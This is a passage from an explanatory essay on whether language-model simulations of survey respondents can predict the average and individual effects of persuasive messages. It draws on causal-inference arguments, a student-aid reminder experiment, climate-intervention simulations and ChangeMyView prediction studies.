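A randomised experiment lets researchers compare simulated answers with real ones, both among people who got the message and among people who did not. Laudy calculates how wrong the estimated effect can be even when these answers match closely. Suppose the simulator always predicts the share of people at or below any point on a 100-point scale to within 5 percentage points, with and without the message. Its estimate of the average effect can then be off by at most 2 × 0.05 × 100, or 10 points. This is a worst case, and the real error would usually be much smaller. Still, a simulator could pass this fairly demanding check and predict an average effect of 8 points when the true average effect is zero.

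With ordinary survey data, researchers can check a simulator's predictions only for the condition without the message. Laudy adds a penalty for extending the simulator to the condition with the message, and expects it to be small when the two conditions are alike and large when the treatment is unlike anything in the simulator's training. The penalty could easily be large for an argument that a chatbot composed for Anna this morning.

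Even if a simulator perfectly matched the distribution of answers in both conditions, the effect on each person would still be unknown. Suppose two women have identical profiles. Without the op-ed, one would answer 20 and the other 40. With it, one would answer 30 and the other 50. The op-ed might move each of them up by 10, or it might persuade one and repel the other, moving the first from 20 to 50 and the second from 40 to 30. The average effect is 10 either way, and an experiment that shows each woman only one condition can't distinguish these cases. A simulator produces a specific pair of answers for each woman, but that pairing is an assumption.

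### Seeing a message and sending one

A system trained on records of what people read and whether they changed their minds afterwards can still get the effect of a message wrong if nobody randomised who read what, even with millions of records. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes between seeing and doing. He writes P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y among cases where X happened to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y when someone sets X to x from outside. A system that learns to predict the records learns the first probability, but a persuader deciding whether to send Anna the op-ed needs the second.

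*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that models that predict sequences, such as language models, can correctly predict what follows an expert's choices but be wrong about what follows their own. Suppose there are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from recordings of the expert, without seeing what he was told, will correctly predict that whichever box he opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, because the expert opened each box half the time. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the true chance is one half. The model has treated its own choice as if the expert had made it, and so as evidence about where the prize is, an error that Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

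The same mistake is easy to make with persuasion. Suppose that thousands of people each try to persuade a friend to support a flat tax. Half of the friends care about fairness and half about the deficit. Each persuader knows which, picks the argument that fits, and succeeds. In the transcripts, both arguments always work. A system trained on these transcripts would succeed half the time with strangers if it had no information about what they cared about. It might also predict that a stranger cares about fairness just because it had sent her the fairness argument.

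Such mistakes can persist over a long exchange. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that paid out 75% of the time and four that paid out 25% of the time. An expert played the best machine in 60% of rounds. They then had a model imitate the expert for 20 rounds without knowing which machine was best. When the model treated its own earlier choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and in two of three runs it settled on a bad machine. When it learned only from the payouts, all three runs ended mostly on the best one. A chatbot with five arguments for the flat tax could likewise keep pressing one that isn't working.

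Ortega and colleagues stress that more data of the same kind would not solve the problem, even if the records contained every possible sequence of events, because the expert's hidden knowledge shaped all of them. If the records reveal what the expert knew, prediction from seeing and prediction from doing agree, and in many practical settings the gap may be negligible. This is an argument for detailed user models, since a system that knows Anna cares about the deficit has the same information as the persuader in the example. But friends also take account of mood, timing and old quarrels, and the transcripts don't show whether a profile covers everything that mattered. The reliable solution is to assign messages at random.

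### Whom to remind about student aid

A large lottery of this kind took place at the City University of New York, where students who receive federal financial aid have to renew their application every year. In 2017 and 2018, the university and the behavioural-science organisation ideas42 sent extra texts and emails to a random selection of community-college students who had not yet renewed. The others got only the usual emails. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) analysed the results for over 53,000 students. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who renewed by the June deadline by 6.4 percentage points, from 37% to 43%.

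Suppose the university could remind only half of its students. An intuitive choice is the half least likely to apply on their own, since they have the most room for improvement. This choice needs no experiment, because records of what students do without reminders are enough to predict who will apply. Athey and colleagues made such predictions from students' demographics and academic records. They also estimated the effect of reminders on each student with a causal forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits students into groups so that the effect differs as much as possible between groups. It then compares reminded and unreminded students who often end up in the same groups. Because the lottery had assigned reminders to about half of every kind of student, the researchers could estimate what each rule for choosing students would have achieved. They always tested a rule on students whose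 data they had not used to build it.

| Who gets the reminders, 2017 | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| A random half | 50% |
| The half least likely to apply | Under a third |
| The half with the largest effects, according to the causal forest | About 68% |
| The half with the largest effects, according to a simple model based on the prediction | About 75% |

Athey and colleagues call the intuitive rule detrimental, meaning that it did worse than choosing at random. They found no evidence that reminders discouraged anyone from applying. Students who were unlikely to apply mostly ignored the reminders, and those with an intermediate chance of applying benefited most.

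The simple model in the last row explains this pattern well. It assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor. If the factor is 1.3, a student with a 5% chance of applying rises to 6.4%, one with a 50% chance to 56.5%, and one with a 90% chance to 92.1%. Using the model requires a prediction of who would apply anyway, but it also requires the experiment, to estimate the factor and check whether the assumption fits.

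The forecasts were useful, since they led to the best rule in the table as well as the worst. Reminding the students most likely to apply also worked well, and it even beat the causal forest when the university could remind a large share of students. But someone with only the forecasts could have made a decent case for starting with either the least likely or the most likely students, and couldn't have told from the forecasts which was right.

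The causal forest estimated the right quantity, the effect on each student, but did worse than the simple model because individual effects are hard to estimate. Even with 25,000 students in the 2017 data, it exaggerated the differences in effects. When its estimates for two groups were 10 points apart, the true effects typically differed by only 6 to 8 points. Athey and colleagues therefore propose hybrids that combine the predictions with the estimated effects and use the experiment's data to decide how much weight to give each. On the real data, a hybrid did about as well as the simple model or slightly worse. In simulations where effects varied much more, it did about as well as the causal forest and better than the simple model.

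They also found that splitting students by one fact, whether they were still enrolled when the reminders went out, separated strong from weak effects about as well as the causal forest's two groups did. Students who had left gained less. A short profile can therefore be valuable if it includes a fact that an experiment has shown to separate strong from weak effects.

The experiment did not test persuasion directly. The reminders changed an action, and many of the students who responded probably already intended to apply. All students in the 2017 reminder group got the same series of texts, so the experiment helps show whom to contact but provides little evidence about which message suits whom. Tailoring messages is harder because the persuader must estimate the effect of each message separately.

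### Must a good enough predictor have learned the causes?

The best reply to this argument is that language models don't learn from survey answers alone. Their training text also contains arguments and the responses to them, people's explanations of what changed their minds, and reports of randomised experiments. A model trained on reports of a thousand persuasion experiments has evidence about the effects of messages, even if it has never sent one. The argument about confounded records therefore applies to only part of what the model has learned. Across many published experiments, simulated average effects also correlate with real ones.

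This reply is right about average effects but much less convincing for Anna. Experimenters can only publish averages, for everyone or for subgroups. A model could learn from these that fairness arguments work better than deficit arguments, or that they work especially well on young liberals. Accounts of changed minds are more personal, but they come from people who did change their minds and chose to write about it, and these people may be wrong about why they changed.

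Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. If this theorem applied to survey forecasting, a sufficiently good forecaster would have to have learned what changes people's opinions, however it was trained.

The theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision to obtain some payoff. The agent's regret is the difference between its expected payoff and the best it could have expected. The changes are what Richens and Everitt call local interventions, which fix a variable at a certain value or alter it by a rule that depends only on the variable itself. A mixture chooses at random between several such interventions. The agent knows which intervention or mixture has occurred. If it has no regret under any mixture, then for almost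 all decision problems its choices are enough to reconstruct the whole causal structure behind the payoff, including variables that the agent never observes. If its regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

An agent's bets can reveal the average effect of a message. Suppose 30% of a group would support the flat tax after reading the op-ed, and an agent bets on whether a random member will say yes or no. With probability q, the member reads the op-ed and answers freely. Otherwise, an experimenter fixes the answer at yes. The chance of a yes is 0.3q + (1 − q), so the agent should bet on yes when q is below 5/7 and on no when it is above. An observer who sees the agent switch at 5/7 can calculate that support after the op-ed is 1 − 1/(2 × 5/7), or 30%. The observer can then repeat this without the op-ed and subtract to find the average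 effect. The effect can therefore be calculated from the policy of any agent that always bets correctly. If the agent switches slightly too early or too late, the result will be slightly off.

Survey forecasting meets two of the theorem's conditions. First, the best decision must depend on the environment, as the best forecast does. Second, the agent's decision must not change any part of the environment that affects the payoff, and a forecast does not change a respondent's answer if she never sees it. Richens and Everitt use prediction as an example of such a task.

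Survey forecasting fails the condition about adaptation, because tests of it mostly involve the same people in much the same world, with no interventions. The theorem requires low regret under interventions on every variable that affects the payoff, alone and in combination. For the flat tax, these variables would include how much people trust Republican senators, what they know about the federal budget and whether they are paying attention. Richens and Everitt expect an agent with narrower abilities to have learned some causal facts but not all of them, which is probably a fair description of language models.

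The tolerance for small regret also matters because, as Richens and Everitt note, a model reconstructed from a forecaster with some regret may lack weak causal relations. Differences in how people react to one message are a good candidate for such relations. In the variance example, a forecaster who ignores individual effects loses only 9 of 909 units of variance, so her regret is small even if someone intervenes and sends everyone the op-ed.

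The proof shows only what a successful agent must have learned, not that training will produce such an agent. If readers of a left-wing newspaper oppose the flat tax more than other people do, the newspaper may have turned them against it, or they may read it because they already held left-wing views. Knowing what someone reads helps to forecast her answer equally well in both cases, but the effect of a persuader giving her the newspaper would be quite different. Richens and Everitt make the same point about prediction tasks in general. Correlational data usually do not determine which of two things causes the other, and no agent can learn this from training data that leave it open.

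Their theorem doesn't cover choosing a persuasive message, because the message, unlike a forecast, is meant to change the person. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. The extension can cover a persuader, but only one that is good at choosing messages under many different conditions, and survey scores don't measure that ability. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), a shorter paper on the same extension, gives an algorithm that reconstructs the causal model from the choices of an agent that always acts optimally. However, the algorithm leaves out the mechanisms of the variables that the agent's decision directly affects, and for a persuader, one of those variables is the reader's response to the message.

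## Can simulated respondents predict the average effect of a message?

Published experiments report average effects, so if language models have learned anything about persuasion from them, they should be able to forecast those averages. Researchers can test this by repeating, on simulated respondents, an experiment whose result they already know. Suppose half the participants in an experiment read Paul's op-ed. The researchers describe each participant to the model, include the op-ed for those who read it, and ask the model to answer a question about the flat tax as that participant would. The simulated effect is the mean simulated answer with the op-ed minus the mean without it. The researchers compare this with the effect among the real participants.

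As with forecasts of answers, correlation and average error can disagree about which simulator is better. The op-eds and simulators below are invented.

| Op-ed's main argument | Effect on people | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 4 | 20 | 3 |
| Simplicity | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Deficit | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Correlation with the effects on people | – | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Average error in points | – | 9.3 | 1.3 |

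Simulator A exaggerates every effect fivefold but ranks the op-eds correctly. Simulator B's estimates are never off by more than 2 points, but it ranks the wrong op-ed first. A campaign that has already decided to send an op-ed should use A to choose which one, while a campaign still deciding whether an op-ed is worth the postage should use B.

### Survey experiments that GPT-4 could forecast

The early evidence was mostly about correlation, and it was encouraging. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated how representative samples would respond to the material in each experiment. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and human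 forecasters did no better. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 matched 119 human experts at predicting the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions, though the older GPT-3.5 did not.

GPT-4's successful predictions are unlikely to come entirely from having read the results. Its training data ended before many of the studies were published, according to *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a later version with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) also describes the successful forecasts as including unpublished studies.

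*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) tests forecasts of experiments in everyday settings rather than in surveys. The forecasts were 78% accurate across 276 field experiments from the economics literature, according to a summary on the website of Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. As with survey forecasts, this figure is hard to interpret without the accuracy of a simple guess, such as always predicting that the intervention works. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* reports that the forecasts were also less reliable where gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved.

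A high correlation across a large archive can also overstate how well a model would choose between messages on the same subject. It is much easier to predict that a strong intervention will do more than a weak one than to predict which of two decent arguments will do better. Suppose a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and are independent of the true effects. In an archive of very different experiments, the true effects might have a standard deviation of 4 points, so the correlation between simulated and true effects would be 4/√(4² + 2²), or 0.89. If a campaign instead used the simulator on twenty drafts of an op-ed on the flat tax, the true effects might have a standard deviation of only 1 point. With the same errors, the correlation would fall to 1/√(1² + 2²), or 0.45.

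### Right order, wrong size

Park and colleagues ran five experiments on all 1,052 of their participants and on simulations of them based on two-hour interviews. The experiments came from a large replication project and tested, for example, whether people judge a harm to be worse if it looks intentional, and whether having power makes people less trusting. The effects ranged from 0.04 to 0.90 in Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' means divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

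With interview and survey answers, the simulated effects correlated at 0.92 with the human ones. But with only five experiments, a standard 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.99, so the simulator could be mediocre or excellent. All five studies also appeared in journals between 2015 and 2017, so the training data of a model released in 2026 probably included them.

Giving the simulations more information about the participants did not visibly improve the correlation. Simulations based only on a short self-description did about as well as those based on an interview, although they had been far worse at predicting survey answers. Averaging across a thousand people removes most of what is particular to each of them, which helps explain why the extra detail made so little difference. Richer profiles did improve predictions of the size of the effects.

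| Information about each person | Median overestimate of the effect |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 8.2 times |
| Self-description | 5.8 times |
| Survey answers | 5.5 times |
| Interview | 5.2 times |
| Interview and survey answers | 4.9 times |

Anyone who used even the best simulations to plan an experiment would recruit too few participants. The number needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so someone who overestimated an effect by a factor of 4.9 would recruit only about 1/24 of the people they needed.

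Some of the inflation arises because Cohen's d divides the difference between groups by the spread of answers within them. Simulated answers usually vary less than people's do. If they vary half as much, d doubles even when the simulated difference between the groups is right, so the factor of 4.9 doesn't mean that simulated opinions moved 4.9 times too far on the answer scale. Park and colleagues credit part of the richer profiles' advantage to a more realistic spread of answers.

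One of the five experiments, on people's willingness to harm someone they see as less than human, had almost no effect on the participants. The human effect of 0.04 could easily be chance. Simulations based on demographic facts gave a significant positive effect of 0.23, and those based on survey answers gave a significant negative effect of −0.16. Only the simulations based on interviews matched the participants in showing no significant effect. The original paper's title says that dehumanisation increases some kinds of violence, so a model with little information about the participants may have relied on the published finding. This case matters more to a persuader than its share of one in five suggests, because Park and colleagues chose experiments whose effects a sample of 1,000 could detect, and many messages have smaller effects. They also say that effects within small subgroups still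 need testing.

### Eleven climate interventions in 62 countries

Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, ran a much larger test that is closer to persuasion. They simulated an experiment on climate change with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The original researchers had randomly given each participant one of 11 interventions or none. Three presented facts or examples, such as the agreement among climate scientists. Four asked people to imagine or feel something, for instance by writing a letter from their future self. The other four appealed to social norms, patriotism or moral values. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and support for climate policies, and did an online task that could get up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji converted all three outcomes to scales from 0 to 100.

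The models received each person's age, gender, country, education, possessions, social status and political orientation, and their estimate of how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. If the person had received an intervention, the prompt also included its text. Li and Ji compared the models with linear regressions that used the same background facts. In the table, individual error is the average distance between a person's real and predicted answer. Effect error is the average distance between the real and predicted effect of one intervention in one country.

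| | Linear regression | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual error: belief | 15.3 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 18.0 |
| Individual error: policy support | 13.9 | 16.1 | 15.2 | 17.2 |
| Individual error: trees | 39.7 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 43.2 |
| Effect error: belief | 3.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Effect error: policy support | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Effect error: trees | 7.2 | 14.5 | 16.4 | 8.4 |

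Li and Ji also tried LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks the influence of weak predictors, and it did about as well as ordinary regression. Averaged over models and outcomes, the language models' errors in predicting individual answers were about 1.07 times those of the two kinds of regression, but their errors in predicting effects were 2.1 times as large. Checking only the individual answers would have made the models seem nearly as good as regression.

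It would also have been hard to tell from the individual errors which countries had good effect estimates. Across countries, the rank correlation between GPT-4o-mini's two kinds of error was 0.22 for belief, 0.12 for policy support and −0.08 for trees. Only Saudi Arabia and Venezuela were among both the ten countries with the smallest individual errors and the ten with the smallest effect errors. Two random lists of ten out of 62 countries would share 1.6 on average.

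### Was the comparison with regressions fair?

The regressions had an advantage because Li and Ji trained them on human answers from this experiment, while the language models saw none in the basic set-up. How much this helped the regressions predict the effects depends on how they were trained, and the paper contains two accounts of the training. According to the methods section, Li and Ji fit a separate regression to the people who received each intervention, so the regressions could learn from human data how answers differed between the groups. Predicting the effects would then mean little more than measuring them on most of the participants and repeating the result for the rest, which would make the comparison quite uneven.

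In the supplement, they fit the regressions to everyone's records together, using demographic information. If the regressions have no variable for the intervention, they predict the same answer for a person with or without the intervention, so their predicted effect is about zero. The comparison would then be fairer, because the regressions would contain no information about effects. It would also be much worse for the language models, because their estimates would be further from the truth than the assumption that none of the interventions works.

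We can't tell from the size of the regressions' errors which account is right, because chance alone would produce errors nearly as large. Dividing 59,508 people among 62 countries and 12 conditions leaves about 80 in each group. If answers about belief have a standard deviation of 20 points within a group, the measured effect of an intervention in one country will differ from its true effect by about 2.5 points on average. Even a perfect forecaster would appear to be off by about 2.5 points, and the regressions were off by 3.0. The factor of 2.1 is therefore not a good measure of how much worse the models were at predicting the true effects. But noise of this size can't explain errors of 6.5 to 12.5 points on belief, so the models did fail there. Gemini's error of 3.3 points on policy support is close to the best that anyone could have achieved.

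All three models were small and well behind the best available in 2026. Li and Ji did not train them for the task. A larger model might do better.

### Prompts that fit people better and effects worse

Li and Ji tried to improve the simulations with two longer prompts. One added the real answers of six demographically similar people from the same country who had been in the same condition. The other told the model to work out the person's environmental values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering.

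The six examples improved the simulated answers in most respects, for instance raising the correlation between the real and simulated rankings of countries from about 0.39 to 0.65. But Claude's error in predicting the effects on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points, and Gemini's from 16.4 to 36.7. Both errors grew even though the prompts for people who had received an intervention included real answers from others who had received it, which gave the models some direct evidence about the outcome.

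Reasoning about values before responding reduced the average effect error by 34% to 41% in all three models. Almost all of the reduction came from belief and policy support. In one model, the error fell from 12.5 to 3.9 points for belief and from 6.5 to 3.5 for policy support, but rose from 8.4 to 8.7 for trees.

The same conflict appeared in two further experiments, where the prompt that was worst at predicting individuals' answers was best at predicting average effects. The first tested six ways of protecting people in 12 countries against climate disinformation. Adding similar people's answers to the prompt gave the smallest individual error, 21.1 points, but an effect error of 19.3. Reasoning about values gave the largest individual error, 29.7 points, but an effect error of only 4.3. The second experiment tested two messages about scientific consensus in 27 countries. Reasoning about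 values was again worst for individuals and best for effects, though by small margins.

### Do the models react to the argument?

A model could predict a positive effect simply because the prompt contains a paragraph about climate change, whatever its content. To test this, Li and Ji edited three interventions and had GPT-4o-mini repeat the simulation. One edit changed only the wording, another removed the persuasive force, and a third reversed it. For example, the original message on scientific consensus states that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that the climate is changing, mainly because of human activity. The weakened version keeps the 99% but describes the causes as still under study. In the reversed version, the scientists agree that the causes are natural.

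The model did react to the content. Removing the persuasive force reduced its effect error on belief by 4.5 points for the consensus message, 2.3 for a message about changing social norms, and 1.2 for the letter from one's future self. Li and Ji compared the simulated effects of the edited texts, which no participant had read, with the human effects of the originals. The model had overestimated the originals' effects, so the smaller errors mean that the simulated effects shrank with a weaker argument, as they should, not that the simulation became more accurate.

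The letter's small change fits a wider pattern. On belief, GPT-4o-mini overestimated the effects of exercises in imagination or emotion by 10.1 points on average, those of facts and examples by 8.1, and those of appeals to norms and values by 3.3. Li and Ji argue that a model can follow an argument because it persuades through its text, whereas an imagination exercise works through an experience that differs from person to person and is mostly not written down. If they are right, the effect of Paul's op-ed is comparatively easy to simulate, though an error of 8 points would still be larger than the effect of many op-eds.

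### Changed minds and unchanged behaviour

The simulations greatly overstated the link between believing in climate change and acting on it. Among the participants, belief and tree planting had a correlation of 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations it was 0.39, even though the model answered the questions about belief and action separately. Prompting the model to reason about values raised it to 0.75. That prompt improved the forecasts of attitudes, but it follows a theory in which values and beliefs lead to behaviour, so it also encouraged the model to derive actions from attitudes.

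The simulations also linked the effects on belief and behaviour too closely. Across countries, the correlation between an intervention's effect on belief and its effect on tree planting was −0.03 among real respondents, but 0.82 in the simulations with the values prompt. Li and Ji told the model that habits, costs and circumstances often make changes in behaviour smaller or slower than changes in views. This reduced the error slightly for one intervention, made no real difference for another, and turned an overestimate into a larger underestimate for the third.

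They suspect the training text is part of the cause. When people write about what they did, they tend to give reasons that fit the action. Somebody who read an alarming article, agreed with it and then did nothing has little to write about. A campaign that wants votes or donations should therefore trust a simulated change in behaviour even less than a simulated change in opinion.

### Twins that got the direction wrong

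Newer models with far more information about each person can still get the direction of an effect wrong. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to build twins for two experiments from the collection that Peng and colleagues had studied. The experiments had 600 participants each and compared opt-in and opt-out versions of choices about organ donation and green energy. The model received all of each participant's answers to the 500-question survey, about 127,000 characters of text.

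One of their estimates combines people and twins. For each participant, it takes the real answer in the condition the person was in and the twin's answer in the other condition. When the two groups are equally large, as they roughly were here, some algebra shows that

combined estimate ≈ ½ × (effect among people) + ½ × (effect among twins)

The effect among the twins alone is therefore about twice the combined estimate minus the human effect. The last column below is this calculation.

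| | Effect among people | Combined estimate | Implied effect among twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ donation | 4 pp | −28 pp | about −60 pp |
| Green energy | 25 pp | −20 pp | about −64 pp |

The effect on people's choices about organ donation may be zero, since its standard error is 4 points, but the effect on green energy is clear, and the twins predicted the opposite effect. The twins could still tell people apart somewhat. Within each condition, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.13 with people's real choices about organ donation and 0.37 with those about green energy. The main problem was a bias that differed between the two conditions, so that β₁ was far from β₀ in Perkowski's model.

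Even with a recent model and hundreds of answers per person, twins can get the direction of an effect wrong. But these experiments changed how a choice was presented rather than giving people an argument, so twins may not misjudge the effect of an op-ed this badly.

Arbour and colleagues recommend a safer use for the twins, which is to run the experiment on people and use the forecasts only to account for differences between participants. This can help even when the forecasts would have predicted the effect wrongly. If the people who happened to get the opt-out version were already keener on green energy, a decent forecast helps to correct for that. With this adjustment, the estimated effects stayed at 4 and 25 points, and their variance fell by 2% for organ donation and 14% for green energy. The 14% reduction is equivalent to recruiting about 16% more participants.

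### What a rough ranking is worth

Simulations often get the direction of an average effect right and can usually separate strong interventions from weak ones. They are less reliable about the size of the effect, and least reliable about behaviour. They exaggerate the effects of some kinds of message more than others, so dividing every estimate by the same factor wouldn't correct them. Going by GPT-4o-mini's average errors on belief, if an imagination exercise and an appeal to norms moved people equally, their simulated effects would be almost 7 points apart. Errors like this would also distort the ranking of different kinds of message, which may well be the ones a campaign most wants to compare.

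Even a poor ranking can be useful, because simulations are cheap to run. In the campaign with twenty drafts, the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. If they follow a bell curve, the best draft will be about 1.9 points better than the average one. A simulator with a correlation of 0.45 would be expected to pick a draft 0.8 points better than average. The campaign could then test the five drafts the simulator ranks highest on real people, which would also show whether any of them works.

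Everyone on the mailing list would receive the winning draft, so this use of simulation improves the generic message that a tailored one would have to beat.

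## Can a model predict which message will move a particular person?

A campaign choosing among twenty drafts for a mailing list needs to know only which works best on average, but someone writing to Anna needs to know how each draft would affect her, which nobody can observe directly. One of the few public records of how individuals react to arguments is ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit. A member posts a view, gives reasons for it and invites others to challenge it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster marks that reply with a delta (Δ). Researchers can then test whether a model can pick out the marked replies.

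### Telling the reply that worked from one that didn't

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 2,262 posts on which at least one direct reply had earned a delta without further discussion. Each successful reply was paired with a randomly chosen unsuccessful reply to the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs. Eight language models were told to play the poster, read the post with one reply at a time, and decide whether the reply had changed their view.

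The researchers measured how well the models agreed with the posters by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Half of the replies had succeeded, so a model that ignored their content would agree with the posters half of the time, however often it said yes. Kappa is therefore twice the share of correct verdicts, minus 1. GPT-5.5 did best, with a kappa of 0.178, or 59% correct. The much smaller and older GPT-4o-mini did worst, with 0.079, or 54%.

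Suppose a persuader shows GPT-5.5 both replies from one of these pairs, sends the one it accepts, and tosses a coin if it accepts both or neither. He would send the successful reply 59% of the time, compared with 50% if he always tossed a coin.

Models differed widely in how many replies they accepted. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the successful replies, but also 75% of the unsuccessful ones. GLM-4.7 accepted 38% and 27%, respectively. The verdicts also depended on the model's role. Gemini accepted about 80% of all replies when it played the poster, but when it judged as an outside observer, it predicted that only about 20% had changed the poster's view. Only 41% of its verdicts were the same in both roles. The poster's actual reaction doesn't depend on the model's role, so at least one of these sets of predictions must contain many errors.

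### What models mistake for a persuasive argument

The models' choices did follow some general rules about what persuades people. Longer replies and replies with links were more likely to earn a delta, and the models were also more likely to accept them. But the models differed from posters on novelty, which Chen and colleagues measured by how few words, apart from very common ones, a reply shared with the original post. Posters were more likely to reward replies with more new vocabulary (an odds ratio of 1.15), while the models were less likely to accept them (0.91). If Anna writes that a flat tax would favour the rich, a model may be more likely to accept a reply that discusses the rich at length than one that raises something she hadn't considered, such as the cost of filing a tax return.

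Confident wording made replies more persuasive to people but made no clear difference to the models. The models responded to features of the post that weren't reliably connected with the outcome, such as how often the poster wrote "I" or "my". They also seemed to underrate emotional appeals. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of posters, but the models accepted only 24% of these replies on average. Only about 60 replies, or 1%, were purely emotional, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

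Different models' answers agreed with each other more than any model's answers agreed with people's, with a kappa between pairs of models of 0.19 to 0.55. Combining several models' answers would therefore leave many mistakes uncorrected, because the models share them.

### Adding the poster's history

The models in this test had no information about the poster except the post itself. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* adds what the poster had written on Reddit before. The system, built at Seoul National University, works in three steps:

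1. A language model reads the post and writes a query about something the post leaves open. For a post on health policy, it might ask whether the poster values individual choice more than the common good.
2. A search program finds the five earlier posts or comments closest in meaning to the query, and a second language model summarises them in a short list of the poster's values, interests and habits of thought.
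3. A third model, the predictor, reads this profile, the post and a comment, and answers yes or no to whether the comment would change the poster's mind.

Nobody knows what the ideal profile of a Reddit user looks like, so the researchers generated 16 candidate profiles at a time, checked how well the predictor did with each, and trained the summarising model to produce profiles like those that led to better predictions. They then scored each record by how well the profiles that included it worked, and trained the first model to write queries that find high-scoring records. They tested the system only on posters whose reactions they had not used in training.

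| Predictor | F1 without profile | F1 with profile | AUC without profile | AUC with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.346 | 0.400 | 0.568 | 0.616 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.328 | 0.466 | 0.654 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.642 | 0.630 |

The profile made a large difference to Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score but only a small one to its AUC, and it did not improve GPT-4o-mini's AUC at all.

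### Why the two scores disagree

F1 combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are correct, and recall is the share of successful comments to which it says yes:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is calculated from the model's underlying scores rather than its yes or no answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is chance. With the profile, Llama-3.3-70B ranks such a pair correctly 68% of the time, compared with 65% without it.

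F1 can rise just because a model labels more comments as persuasive, even if its ranking of them doesn't improve. Suppose Anna receives ten comments, two of which would change her mind, and the model ranks those two second and fourth. If it labels its top two comments as persuasive, it is right about one and misses the other comment that would change her mind, so F1 is 0.50. If it labels its top four as persuasive, it finds both but also includes two that wouldn't change her mind, and F1 rises to 0.67. The AUC is 0.81 in both cases because the ranking is the same.

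Something like this probably explains part of the gain. When the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini profiles made by three older methods, its F1 fell from 0.253 to between 0.08 and 0.11, while its AUC stayed above 0.61. It still ranked the comments about as well as before, but it presumably predicted "no" for almost all of them.

Unlike AUC, F1 also depends on how common successes are. A model that predicts success for every comment scores 0.13 if 7% of comments succeed and 0.33 if 20% do. The paper reports about 2.5 successful and 35 unsuccessful comments per test post, a success rate of about 7%, but the main test included only some of these comments, so it is unclear what baseline the F1 scores should be compared with.

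A persuader who will send one comment anyway needs a good ranking of the options and has no use for a better cutoff between yes and no. Even the gain of 0.03 in AUC may overstate how much a profile would help him. The measure appears to pool comments on different posts. If it does, a profile can improve it by showing which posters change their minds easily. A persuader could use that to choose Beth over Anna, but not to decide what to write to either of them. The test also covered only 168 posts by 69 people.

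GPT-5, the newest predictor in the study, gained the least, with F1 rising from 0.372 to 0.379. The researchers had trained the rest of the system for GPT-4o-mini. They expect a larger gain if they retrain it for GPT-5, but retraining would be expensive.

### A good profile for one model is not a good profile for another

Demographic facts barely improved the predictions. Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.657 when the profile contained only demographic attributes inferred from the poster's history, and 0.654 with no profile. Giving the model more raw text lowered its F1, from 0.37 with the poster's ten latest records to 0.26 with the latest 500.

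The information a profile should include seemed to depend on the subject. When Llama-3.1-8B made the predictions on topics other than politics and morality, profiles that gained more statements about personality tended to work better for posts that interpreted something and worse for posts that evaluated something. There were only 44 such posts, so this contrast could be chance. With the same predictor, the trained profiles improved on untrained ones for moral and other topics but not for politics. The researchers suggest that group loyalty may dominate political persuasion. If so, tailoring an argument about the flat tax to Anna's values would be less likely to persuade her.

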